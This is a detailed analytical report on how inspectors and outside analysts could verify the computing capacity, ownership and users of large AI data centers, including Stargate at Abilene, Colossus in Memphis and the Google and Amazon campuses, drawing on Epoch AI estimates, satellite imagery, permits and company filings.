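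Epoch AI faced a similar question in its database. It groups buildings that are close together, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, and share a chip owner or a facility operator. It lists Microsoft's project separately from the Stargate campus at Abilene, even though Crusoe is developing both. It also has a separate entry for another Stargate campus 20 km away in Shackelford County, where Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them, but a different developer, Vantage, is constructing the buildings. A boundary based on the fence would therefore combine Microsoft's project with OpenAI's and leave out the Shackelford County campus, whereas a boundary based on who owns and uses the chips would exclude Microsoft's project and include Shackelford County.

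The most workable arrangement would probably treat the OpenAI-Oracle campus as the main accounting unit, with a separate entry for each building so that inspectors can trace discrepancies. Microsoft would have its own account, and inspectors would have the right to check movements of chips and power between the two accounts. Each chip would need one identifier that both its owner and its user report, so that inspectors could match the two lists without counting any chip twice.

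### How Epoch AI estimates capacity from outside

No inspectorate has access to Abilene at present, so the public figures depend on company statements and on methods such as those described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Analysts first identify the site. An AI data center usually has cooling equipment around or on top of the building, rows of backup generators and a substation, and this combination distinguishes it from a warehouse or factory.

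They then count the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At Abilene, satellite images show rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which the analysts recognize as air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI has collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical relationship between the number of fans on a chiller and the heat it can remove. Two formulas turn the result into power:

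IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak overhead ratio

The cooling overhead accounts for the additional heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch AI normally assumes that the ratio in the second formula is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. If a building has 60 chillers that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, and the cooling overhead is 1.2, its IT power is 100 megawatts. With a ratio of 1.4, its total facility power is 140 megawatts.

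Analysts then estimate the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power that one chip needs, including its share of the server, the network and other equipment. When they do not know the chip type, they infer it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. They then convert the number of chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI trusts the reverse calculation more, because a known number of chips gives a better estimate of power than one based on the chillers.

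Crusoe disclosed 50,000 chips per building at Abilene. Each building has 103 megawatts of IT power, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment. Each chip counts for about 2.5 H100s, which gives 127,000 H100-equivalents per building.

Analysts also look at permits and company statements. Developers need air quality permits for gas turbines and diesel generators, and the applications often include other details, such as the blueprints in the application for the first two Abilene buildings. A filing with a Texas regulator gave the expected completion date for four data halls in the second building. In March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished from above, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two, which suggested to analysts that they were not yet in full operation.

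Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. Some came from direct reports and others from its own cooling and chip models. It settled on 147 megawatts as the most trustworthy. At that figure, the eight buildings would total 1,176 megawatts, which is close to the 1.2 gigawatts that Crusoe advertises. The lowest and highest estimates would put the campus at 1,112 and 1,520 megawatts.

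The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the sources are not all independent. Oracle's figure of 618 megawatts for six buildings is exactly 103 megawatts per building, which Epoch AI notes Crusoe had already reported. Oracle's figure shows that the two companies are consistent with each other, but their consistency would be little evidence of the actual capacity if both had the same reason to misstate it.

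Oracle's chip deliveries offer a somewhat better check. Converge Digest reported that Abilene had received more than 96,000 chips by Oracle's second quarter of fiscal 2026, close to the 100,000 that two buildings should hold. Oracle later delivered 131,000 from June to August 2026, which it said was 1.9 times the previous quarter's number. That implies about 69,000 from March to May and about 200,000 over the two quarters, enough to fill four more buildings. These are still company figures, but Oracle presumably counted deliveries separately from Crusoe's estimates of what a building could hold.

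Even the word "chip" needs a definition. Crusoe (2025) wrote that each building could operate up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a server rack with 72 chips, so read literally, this means an implausible 3.6 million chips per building, with less than 30 watts for each. Epoch AI takes such phrases to mean 50,000 individual chips, and notes that one GB200 module contains two. If a company declared modules and inspectors counted chips, the company would appear to have hidden half its chips.

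### How large the error could be

Epoch AI calculates that 80 percent of its IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two, because a chiller's capacity depends on how the operator runs it, but Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's result was between 77 and 118 percent of it. For one building at Google's Omaha site, the model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit implied. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit some of these reference figures, so it may be less accurate on unfamiliar sites. Epoch AI's analysts once obtained 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too high for the building, because they had mistaken one type of cooler for another.

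Applied to an estimate of 824 megawatts, a factor of 1.4 gives a range of roughly 590 to 1,150 megawatts:

824 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 589 MW, and 824 × 1.4 ≈ 1,154 MW

The gap on the lower side is about 235 megawatts. Epoch AI's figures for the site imply about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so the gap equals about 291,000 H100-equivalents, more than two buildings contain. Suppose the campus had 824 megawatts and Oracle declared 590. An outside estimate of 824 would cast doubt on the declaration but could not refute it, because if errors are equally likely in both directions, an estimate would be too high by a factor of 1.4 or more about one time in ten.

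The range is probably too wide for Abilene, which has an unusual number of public documents and two companies that publish figures. It is better suited to a site where analysts must rely on the chillers alone, as they probably would for a campus in an uncooperative state.

The factor also covers only IT power, and converting power to computing capacity adds further errors. For Microsoft's buildings, Epoch AI assumes Rubin chips and projects about 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, nearly 1.8 times the figure for the Oracle campus. If Oracle switched one building to Rubin chips at the same power, the building's capacity would rise from 127,000 to about 227,000 H100-equivalents, with no visible change to the chillers outside.

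Timing can matter just as much, and sources disagree about when the third and fourth buildings came online. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that four buildings were operating. It later moved the start of the third and fourth to late May, after Oracle had said on April 22 that 200 megawatts were in operation, enough for two buildings. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reported in June, citing Crusoe, that the third and fourth were still offline. Chip deliveries are also more consistent with a later start. If Oracle filled the buildings in order, it had delivered only about 69,000 of the 100,000 chips for those two by the end of May.

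Epoch AI estimated when the last two buildings would start operating by comparing construction photographs. In March, Building 8 looked much as Building 3 had seven months before it started operating, so the analysts assumed Building 8 would start seven months later. If the last two buildings were still empty at the beginning of December, the campus had 618 megawatts and 764,000 H100-equivalents, which is 255,000 H100-equivalents fewer than if both were running. That difference is almost as large as the gap between the estimate and the lower bound given by the factor of 1.4, and it would remain even if every chiller had been measured perfectly.

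The total power of a single campus is also harder to estimate precisely than the same total spread across several small sites. If the same 824 megawatts were split among eight sites of 103 megawatts each, and each estimate had an independent error of the size that Epoch AI reports, the errors would partly cancel in the total. The 80 percent range would narrow from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of about 1.13, which would put the total between roughly 730 and 930 megawatts.

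Errors in the method do not cancel across sites. If Epoch AI's formula overstated the capacity of a new chiller model, the estimate for every site with that chiller would be too high. If half the variance were shared between sites, the factor for the total would be about 1.29, and if all of it were shared, the factor would be 1.4 again. Abilene's total is close to the fully shared case because it is one building's figure multiplied by eight. The trapped air bubbles at Rokkasho had a similar effect.

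Even if estimation errors cancelled out across dispersed sites, those sites would not be easier to verify in general. A more accurate total does not show which of the eight estimates is wrong, and it includes only the sites that analysts have found. Deliberate omissions would not cancel out, because a violator would understate capacity everywhere.

### What counts and meters would add

If inspectors could enter the halls, they could count the chips instead of estimating their number from the cooling fans. The count would avoid the uncertainty that comes from estimating chiller capacity, cooling overhead and power per chip. Inspectors could also read the chips' labels to learn which generation Oracle had installed, and see whether Buildings 7 and 8 were full. Sampling would still introduce some error, and inspectors would still need to search for chips that were not on the declared list.

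Between visits, a power meter on the supply to the computing equipment would measure IT power directly, without any assumption about cooling. If the meter were accurate to 1 percent, the downward uncertainty at full load would fall from 235 megawatts to about 8 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents. But meters measure consumption, not capacity, so the readings would have dropped during the winter outage although no chips had left the site. They also would not show a change to a newer generation of chips.

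Inspectors would also need to meter every power source. Crusoe supplies the campus with both grid electricity and power from its own gas turbines, according to *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026). Published figures for the gas plant range from 300 to 350 megawatts, enough for roughly 260,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene's ratio of facility power to IT power. An inspectorate that read only the grid meter could therefore miss about as much computing as the meter was meant to detect. Microsoft's plant will be much larger, and if the two sites ever shared a power line, inspectors would need a meter on that as well.

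Counting chips and metering power would not identify who is using the campus. If OpenAI gave up half the campus and Oracle rented it to another developer, the serial numbers would stay the same and the power readings might hardly change.

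## Colossus at Memphis: a dedicated campus that changed users

xAI installed Colossus 1 in a Memphis data center in 2024 to develop its Grok models. In May 2026 the data center's owner leased all of it to a competitor, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The change of user did not require any change to the building's exterior.

By then the site also had a new owner, SpaceX, which acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Elon Musk already controlled both companies. The AI business has since used several names, including SpaceXAI.

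### From one factory to a cluster in two states

Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory in south Memphis. Heffernan, in *SpaceX*, repeats the company's claim that it built the first stage in 122 days and needed another 92 to double the site to 200,000 chips. Epoch AI dates the doubling later, putting the site at 100,000 H100-equivalents in early September 2024 and 200,000 in mid-February 2025.

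xAI bought the site for Colossus 2, also in Memphis, in March 2025. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, reports that it became operational in January 2026. Epoch AI's timeline already has 280,000 H100-equivalents there in October 2025. Either some chips were running before the official opening, or Epoch AI counted equipment that was in place but not yet in use.

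The project then spread across the state border to Southaven, Mississippi, where it has its gas power plant and some of its newer data centers. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*, a Russian report based on Data Center Dynamics, lists three buildings or sites within Colossus 2 (Macrohard, Macrohardrr and Minihard) with room for 770,000 chips in total. Musk has announced two more in Southaven, with room for another 420,000.

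Colossus 2 got its main connection to the public grid late. On December 1, 2026, Skidmore reported that the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power utility, had connected the site. Musk said this would add almost a gigawatt, but the utility did not confirm the figure. Before then, a verifier would presumably have learned little from the utility about the site's power supply, since much of it came from turbines in another state. The site will also have 3.3 gigawatt-hours of battery storage, according to *Colossus 2 набирает мощность* (2026). That is enough to run 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment for about two and a half hours, so short-term readings from a grid meter might not match what the chips are doing.

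### Design checks in a reused building

Design information verification works best while a building is under construction. Colossus 1 is in a former factory whose walls, roof and floor had been in place for years before xAI arrived, and the factory's original plans were for a different use.

The speed of the conversion would also have been a problem. Under the IAEA's older six-month rule, xAI would have had to submit design information about two months before the 122-day conversion started, when it might not have had a detailed design. If it had filed one on the first day of work, inspectors would have had four months to study it, visit the site and install their equipment, compared with years at Rokkasho.

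Inspectors could still check much from inside. They could follow the new power cables and cooling pipes that a conversion exposes to see whether any led to rooms missing from the declaration. They could also scan the finished interior and compare it with the factory's old plans.

Analysts who rely on satellite images lose more evidence when a data center is built in a converted factory. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by the Federation of American Scientists, which has long tracked nuclear sites, lists eight stages of construction to look for: site clearing, planning of the data hall, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning. In a converted factory, the first six are mostly over before the AI project begins. The study also suggests that images of exposed foundations could show how many rows of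 racks the builder plans to install. That would be valuable evidence of capacity, but it is unavailable for a building that already has a roof.

The two newest sites in Southaven show that new construction is easier to observe than a conversion. At Gun Range, a former training center for police and firefighters, SpaceX planned two new single-story buildings. At Spam, it planned to convert a single-story warehouse that had stored the canned meat of that name. Analysts could photograph the foundations at Gun Range but not at Spam, where the building already stood. FAS advises that a large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, and Spam would have fitted that description until its cooling equipment arrived. ServerNews reports that Gun Range is meant for training and Spam for inference, which means running finished models to answer users' requests, but photographs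 of foundations or a roof would not confirm either use.

### What the FAS study found at Colossus 1

The FAS study tests what an analyst can learn from ordinary optical satellite images. It first describes how the parts of a large data center appear in images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better, then applies this guide to two sites. It uses Colossus 1 to test whether an analyst can identify equipment at a working data center, and a site in the United Arab Emirates to test whether images can track construction. The study covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may sit inside existing buildings and lack distinctive features.

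The analyst studied Colossus in an image from October 19, 2025. The main hall had a flat white roof and was much larger than anything around it. FAS acknowledges, however, that such a hall might not be identifiable without the equipment beside it. That equipment included cooling towers with large fans, air-cooled chillers with many small ones, rows of backup generators, gas turbines and three electrical substations.

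The substations gave the most precise result. In July 2024, the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published a satellite image marked with an existing 8-megawatt substation and the site of a future 150-megawatt one. The third substation in the October 2025 image was about the same size as the second, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. A statement from the utility in May 2025 supports this. According to the utility, xAI was receiving 150 megawatts, 8 from the old substation and 142 from the new one, and had requested another 150, for which a further substation was under construction.

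The 300-megawatt total was therefore well founded, but most of the information came from the utility. Without the second substation's published capacity, the analyst would have had no reference for estimating the third's. In a country whose utility published nothing, the same image would have supported a much weaker conclusion.

The study relies on Epoch AI's method for estimating power from cooling equipment, which gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts. FAS considers this consistent with the published 300 megawatts, but 200 or 500 would have been equally consistent. Colossus had about 200,000 chips for its 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including its share of the cooling. If xAI had declared 300 megawatts and built 500, the extra 200 could have supplied about 133,000 more chips, and the cooling estimate would not have revealed them. The study is also not an independent test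 of Epoch AI's work, because its author had helped annotate Epoch AI's images.

FAS is more cautious than Koopmanschap and Barten about whether analysts can find large sites. It warns that even very large data centers may look too generic to identify unless analysts already know where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten derived their 10-megawatt threshold from a sample of images, and searching a whole country is much harder. Colossus 1 was easy to find because xAI and the utility had disclosed its location.

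### Counting turbines and judging permits

Overhead photography at Memphis is best known for its counts of gas turbines. FAS reports that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but photographs from a flight that campaigners commissioned in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and by July 2025 it had approval for 15 permanent ones. The satellite image from that October showed 12.

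Turbines are well suited to this kind of check because they stand outdoors, they are large enough to count one by one, and a permit can limit their number. Counting them also revealed power that the utility's figures did not cover. In May 2025 the utility was supplying 150 megawatts, about half of what 200,000 chips would need at 1.5 kilowatts each. If all the chips were running, the turbines must have supplied most of the rest.

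FAS calls the 35 turbines a "clear violation" of xAI's permits, but that is disputable. According to ServerNews, xAI relied on an exemption in the federal Clean Air Act to run up to 35 turbines for up to a year without a permit, and regulators approved 15 turbines only in 2025, under a permit that lasts until 2027. If that is right, no limit of 15 applied when the aircraft flew over, and the legal question was whether the exemption covered turbines of this kind. The two accounts also disagree about whether the 15 approved turbines were permanent. A photograph can show that there were 35 turbines, but whether they were legal depends on the permits and on how regulators and courts interpret the exemption.

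The dispute in Mississippi has followed a similar course on a larger scale. In February 2026, a group including the NAACP, a civil rights organization, announced plans to sue over 27 turbines in Southaven that it said had no permits. It later put the number at 57. State regulators then granted a permit for 41 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, and upheld it on appeal in November. Skidmore adds that the company reportedly agreed to remove 69 turbines over the following year. The company failed to have the NAACP's lawsuit dismissed, and the case was still going ahead.

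An inspectorate would have to distinguish between these turbine figures, since 27 and 57 are allegations from different dates, 41 comes from a permit, and 69 is the number due for removal. None of them is a count of the turbines running on a particular day. Heat-sensing satellites might help provide that count. FAS proposes research on them and mentions a commercial one, launched in March 2026, that can distinguish features about 3.5 meters across.

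Permits can also lag behind construction. In October 2026, according to ServerNews, SpaceX disclosed that Mississippi's environmental regulator had accused its subsidiary MZX Tech of starting earthworks and building before it had the required stormwater permit coverage. The regulator sought up to $25,000 for each day of violation, or about $6.1 million for three sites, which equals a combined 244 days at the maximum rate. SpaceX said it was cooperating. Analysts who waited for the permits would have learned of the construction late, and would also have needed to know that MZX Tech belonged to SpaceX.

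### Ajman: an announcement that the images contradicted

At the study's other site, in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna was building on open ground. In October 2024, it announced a data center with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each and said that it had broken ground. A free satellite image from the day before the announcement confirmed that work had begun. Although each pixel covered ten meters, the image showed the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth.

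Khazna's next claim, on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete, was probably untrue. An image taken 18 days earlier, on April 3, showed bare ground where part of the foundation should have been. That gap leaves a little room for doubt, but images from May and June still showed workers building the foundation layers, and the metal framework was only nearing completion in late August. FAS allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

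Khazna had also said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In April it moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. FAS considers that date much more realistic, since most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

Khazna had exaggerated its progress, as a company seeking customers and investors might. A violator would have the opposite motive, to describe a finished hall as unfinished or leave it out altogether. The same series of images would help detect that too, provided the hall was a new building. Colossus 1 was set up in an existing building, so images could not show a steel frame going up.

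Analysts also used satellite images to challenge an exaggerated claim about Colossus 2. Musk spoke of bringing a gigawatt into operation, but ServerNews reports that the images showed enough cooling equipment for only 350 megawatts. That gap is far larger than the method's uncertainty.

### The lease and the other tenants

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, which it put at more than 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* reports that the stated purpose was to give Claude's paying subscribers more capacity. That suggests the site would be used for inference, whereas xAI had built it largely for training.

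None of this required a new substation, chiller or roof. The substations, towers and turbines that FAS identified would look the same no matter which company's models were running.

The public learned the terms because SpaceX was about to sell shares and had to inform investors. According to its May 20 filing, which Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and either side could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Tesla Mag reports that the notice provision applied after the first three months and that the agreements covered about 325,000 chips, which would put about 100,000 at Colossus 2. Several press reports, including Bavto (2026), attributed the whole price to Colossus 1, so an inspectorate that relied on them would have missed Anthropic's share of Colossus 2.

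The terms have since changed. In a November 10 filing described in IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*, Anthropic put its total commitment at up to $120.5 billion and said it expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, probably in December. Neither side can now cancel during the agreements' initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, the 90-day notice applies again, so the earliest exits would be around April and June.

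Securities filings are a poor substitute for declarations to an inspectorate. SpaceX named Anthropic in May, but its third-quarter report identified its largest customer, which accounted for 34.5 percent of revenue, only as "Customer B". Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on an unnamed source, that this customer was Anthropic. Only one other customer accounted for more than 10 percent of revenue, and it may have been the US government. A tenant that rented 20,000 chips could easily have gone unmentioned.

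Colossus 2 gained several users. SpaceX said in May that it was training Grok 5 there. Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, began renting chips in July for $150 million a month, according to Wccftech. Google agreed to rent about 110,000 chips from October, though the published terms do not make clear which building they are in. Epoch AI's list of Colossus 2 users, from about June 2026, consists of SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a programming software company that SpaceX bought in August.

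Colossus 2 was therefore built as a dedicated campus but is now shared. Its tenants may not have fixed areas within it. According to Tesla Mag, SpaceX acknowledged in its prospectus that it would have to balance its own needs, such as training Grok 5, against those of its customer. If it does this by switching chips from one company's work to another's, a declaration that assigned each user a hall could become inaccurate even though no servers had moved.

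The contract also affects who can report on the computing done there. Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data, so SpaceX could probably declare that Anthropic was using 220,000 chips but not what it was computing on them. Before the lease, one company could have declared both the number of chips in use and what they were computing.

The same problem affects past records. In a version of its timeline that appears to date from about June 2026, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 on every date back to August 2024, almost 21 months before the lease. It seems to have applied the current user to the site's whole history. This does little harm in a table about data center growth, but an inspectorate that kept its records this way would begin an investigation of a March 2025 training run by questioning the wrong company.

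### Distance between the sites

SpaceX described the lease as a way to earn money from unused capacity. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a less flattering account from Bloomberg. SpaceX had run into latency (delays in exchanging data) when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles (16 kilometers) away, and aging network equipment and a mix of chip generations made the problem worse. By Musk's count, Colossus 1 has 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s from the newer Blackwell family, while Colossus 2 uses only Blackwell chips.

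The two explanations are compatible, since chips that are hard to use for Grok would be available to rent out. Profit alone may have been reason enough. According to *SpaceX-Aktie*, the New York Times reported that Musk told employees that renting computing capacity to competitors was more lucrative than using it for SpaceX's own products.

The technical problems that made Colossus 1 difficult to combine with neighboring campuses gave a verifier reason to count it as a separate unit. It is also farther from the other campuses than Epoch AI's 10-kilometer rule of thumb for a single data center allows. However, those problems depended on the network and chips of the time, and a company with better methods for long-distance training could overcome them without moving any of the sites.

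### Four power figures for Memphis

Published figures for the size of Colossus in late 2026 differ by hundreds of megawatts, partly because they cover different areas and dates.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it appears to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | 946 MW | Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 |
| September 17 | 1,290 MW | IT power of Colossus 1 and 2 together, credited to Epoch AI |
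| September 30 | 1,700 MW | SpaceX's own "nameplate" figure for all its chips |
| Late November | 1,246 MW | Epoch AI's estimate of IT power for Colossus 2 |

*Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the load of the Memphis campus as 1,290 megawatts. This probably covers Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together, rather than being an earlier version of Epoch AI's 1,246 megawatts. Subtracting 946 megawatts for Colossus 2 leaves 344, which is about right for Colossus 1. The chip counts support this reading. Heffernan gives 670,000 chips, and subtracting Musk's figure of 230,000 for Colossus 1 leaves 440,000. Epoch AI's early November estimate for Colossus 2 was 1.11 million H100-equivalents, according to *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026). At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the ratio at Abilene, that is about 444,000 chips.

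Between September and late November, Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 alone rose by 300 megawatts. Epoch AI now estimates the site's computing capacity at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,180 per megawatt. The earlier figures give almost the same ratio, 1,173, so Epoch AI probably did not change its assumptions about the type of chip. It most likely added a newly operating building, although a revised estimate of the cooling equipment would also have raised both numbers together.

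Musk's announcements support the first explanation, but only roughly. On September 25, he said that Colossus 2 had 550,000 chips, that another 220,000 would be fully operational within a week, and that 220,000 more would follow in November. That schedule would have put the total at 770,000 in October and 990,000 by the end of November. Epoch AI's estimate rose by the equivalent of about 146,000 chips, to about 590,000. Either SpaceX was behind schedule or Epoch AI's estimates were out of date.

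SpaceX's figure of 1.7 gigawatts uses a different definition. Heffernan explains that the company multiplies the number of installed chips by the power each one draws. A chip would then count from the day SpaceX installed it, even if it had no electricity. Skidmore similarly notes that it is unclear how much of the equipment behind Musk's claim of more than a gigawatt in Memphis was operating. A declaration form would need separate lines for chips installed, chips connected to power and chips in use, as well as a fixed list of the buildings in "Colossus 2".

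### How often a declaration would need updating

An annual declaration filed on January 1, 2026, would have become outdated several times during the year:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Site |
|---|---|---|
| February 2 | SpaceX acquires xAI, the owner | Both |
| May | Anthropic becomes a user | All of Colossus 1, part of Colossus 2 |
| July | Reflection AI becomes a user | Colossus 2 |
| August | SpaceX acquires Cursor, a user | Colossus 2 |
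| October | Google's rental period begins | Unclear |

Users could begin to change more often. Bavto reports that in the first weeks of the third quarter SpaceX signed six-month contracts worth $6.7 billion, starting in October. That is about $1.1 billion a month, enough to pay for roughly 130,000 to 290,000 chips at the prices Anthropic and Google had agreed to. Some of this may be extra capacity for existing customers, but if the rest went to new ones, a data center's worth of chips could change users twice a year.

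Quarterly declarations would still leave long gaps. If xAI's successor had declared itself the user of Colossus 1 in March and next reported on June 30, the inspectorate would have learned about Anthropic 55 days after the announcement. If the whole site had changed users at once, its 280,000 H100-equivalents could have done 15.4 million H100-equivalent days of work in that time, as much as 100,000 H100s could do in five months. The same delay would be much less serious at a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which could do only as much work in 55 days as 100,000 H100s could do in less than six.

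Monthly reports would reduce the gap but not close it, because 31 days at Colossus 1 still equal nearly three months of work by 100,000 H100s. The better rule would require notice before a new user gets access to the chips, and a monthly statement confirming that nothing else has changed. This would not be a heavy burden, because the owner and the user must negotiate a contract anyway. The 90-day clauses would help with departures, since an inspectorate that received a copy of the cancellation would know three months ahead that a user was leaving. The clauses provide no such warning of arrivals. Anthropic's capacity began to ramp up in the month it announced the deal.

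In a declaration, a campus's purpose is harder to keep up to date than its user. Anthropic could switch Colossus 1 overnight from answering subscribers' requests to training a new model, without needing a new contract with SpaceX. Rules could still require advance notice of training runs above a certain size, but the inspectorate would need records from the chips or the network to know whether Anthropic had complied.

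## Google and Amazon: frontier AI in facilities shared with cloud customers

Google's campuses around Columbus, Ohio, have combined different kinds of work for years, whereas xAI built Colossus 2 for itself and only later took in outside tenants. Google opened its first data center in the suburb of New Albany in 2019. Since 2022 it has also sold cloud services from a Columbus "region", a group of data centers that customers rent from as a single location. According to the newsletter *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, the same campuses support Search, Gmail, Maps and YouTube, and New Albany and Columbus are the main training sites for Gemini, Google's family of frontier models.

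### How much of Columbus and Omaha is AI

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated around the start of 2026 that Google's Columbus sites had more than 1 gigawatt of computing capacity, about 500 megawatts of it for AI, according to *Data Centers 2026* (2026). SemiAnalysis works from permits, property records, power data and satellite images. It is easier to estimate a building's total power from these sources than to tell which servers are inside, so the AI share is probably less certain than the total.

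Epoch AI gives newer estimates for three of the Ohio sites in its entries *Google New Albany*, *Google Columbus* and *Google Lancaster*. Google's other large cluster is around Omaha, Nebraska, and extends into Iowa. Epoch AI covers Omaha itself, as well as other parts of the cluster in *Google Council Bluffs (East)*, *Google Papillion* and *Google Lincoln*.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW | User |
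|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Albany, Ohio | 333 MW | 324,000 | 970 | Google DeepMind (speculative) |
| Columbus, Ohio | 303 MW | 332,000 | 1,100 | Google DeepMind (speculative) |
| Lancaster, Ohio | 137 MW | 130,000 | 950 | None named |
| Omaha, Nebraska | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 | Google DeepMind (speculative) |
| Council Bluffs (East), Iowa | 237 MW | 339,000 | 1,430 | Google DeepMind (speculative) |
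| Papillion, Nebraska | 237 MW | 101,000 | 430 | Google DeepMind (speculative) |
| Lincoln, Nebraska | 141 MW | 198,000 | 1,400 | None named |

The Ohio sites total 773 megawatts and 786,000 H100-equivalents, and the Omaha cluster totals 852 megawatts and 837,000 H100-equivalents. Growth since SemiAnalysis's 500-megawatt estimate for Ohio explains only part of the difference, because Epoch AI's timelines put the same three sites at 686 megawatts in January 2026, close to the date of that estimate. Epoch AI's published formula converts a building's whole IT power into AI chips, with no deduction for ordinary servers. If ordinary servers explained the entire 186-megawatt gap between the two estimates, Epoch AI's January figure would have been about 180,000 H100-equivalents too high.

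The two organizations may also have counted different buildings. The newsletter lists six working data centers on Google's main New Albany campus, while Epoch AI lists four, probably because it mostly leaves out facilities that opened before 2024.

The omission is larger at Council Bluffs, where Epoch AI's entry covers only the eastern buildings. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) put the older western part of the site at close to 300 megawatts. They believed that one building there held a vast number of TPUs, but that Google used significant capacity for traditional work. An accounting unit limited to the eastern buildings would leave out the western TPUs, while one that covered the whole site would include a great deal of equipment unrelated to AI.

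Chip generation affects estimated computing capacity here, as it does at Abilene. Omaha, Council Bluffs (East) and Papillion each have 237 megawatts, but their estimated capacities range from 101,000 to 339,000 H100-equivalents. Papillion has the lowest estimate because its buildings opened earlier and Epoch AI assumes they hold older TPUs.

Revising the assumed chip types can also greatly change an estimate of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that in November 2026 the organization cut its estimate for a Huawei site at Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents after such a revision. The power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts.

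### Amazon's standard buildings and its campus for Anthropic

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has buildings that are fairly easy to recognize. Epoch AI confirmed a site in Madison County, Mississippi, by comparing its buildings with an Amazon data center in Indiana. But the standard AWS building has no obvious cooling fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover it. The building can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors.

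By Epoch AI's figures, one Trainium2-generation chip equals about 0.6 H100-equivalents, so a building with 30,000 of them would have about 18,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten expected cooling equipment to look out of place on a small building with 10,000. Such equipment does not stand out on a standard AWS building. Analysts can see the building and its backup generators from above, but they cannot easily tell whether the halls contain Trainium chips or web servers. Epoch AI expects this standard design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

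Amazon also has a dedicated campus within its cloud business, at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* names Amazon as the owner of the chips and Anthropic as their user, this time without the label "speculative". The site has 1,037 megawatts of IT power, the second most of any site Epoch AI knows, and 818,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, the third most. It occupies 1,200 acres (490 hectares), according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that 18 buildings are operating, and 14 more should bring the site to 1,925 megawatts in early 2028.

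New Carlisle cools its chips with outside air too, so analysts cannot count fans there either. Epoch AI relied mainly on the dates when roofs and generators were finished to estimate when each group of buildings started operating. It could check this estimate against one statement by the head of AWS, who said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. That number matched the seven buildings that Epoch AI thought were in operation.

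That check worked because the campus had one type of chip and one main purpose. Sixteen buildings already had roofs by then. At a shared site, 500,000 chips could have been spread across 14 half-filled buildings or housed in seven full ones.

New Carlisle is only part of what Amazon provides to Anthropic. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Claude was running on 1 million Trainium2 chips in Project Rainier, the two companies' joint program. An unnamed source told him that the project extended across Indiana, Pennsylvania and Mississippi, though Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* marks Anthropic's use of the Mississippi site as speculative. If 500,000 of the chips were in Indiana, even a perfect account of New Carlisle might have covered only about half of the project's chips.

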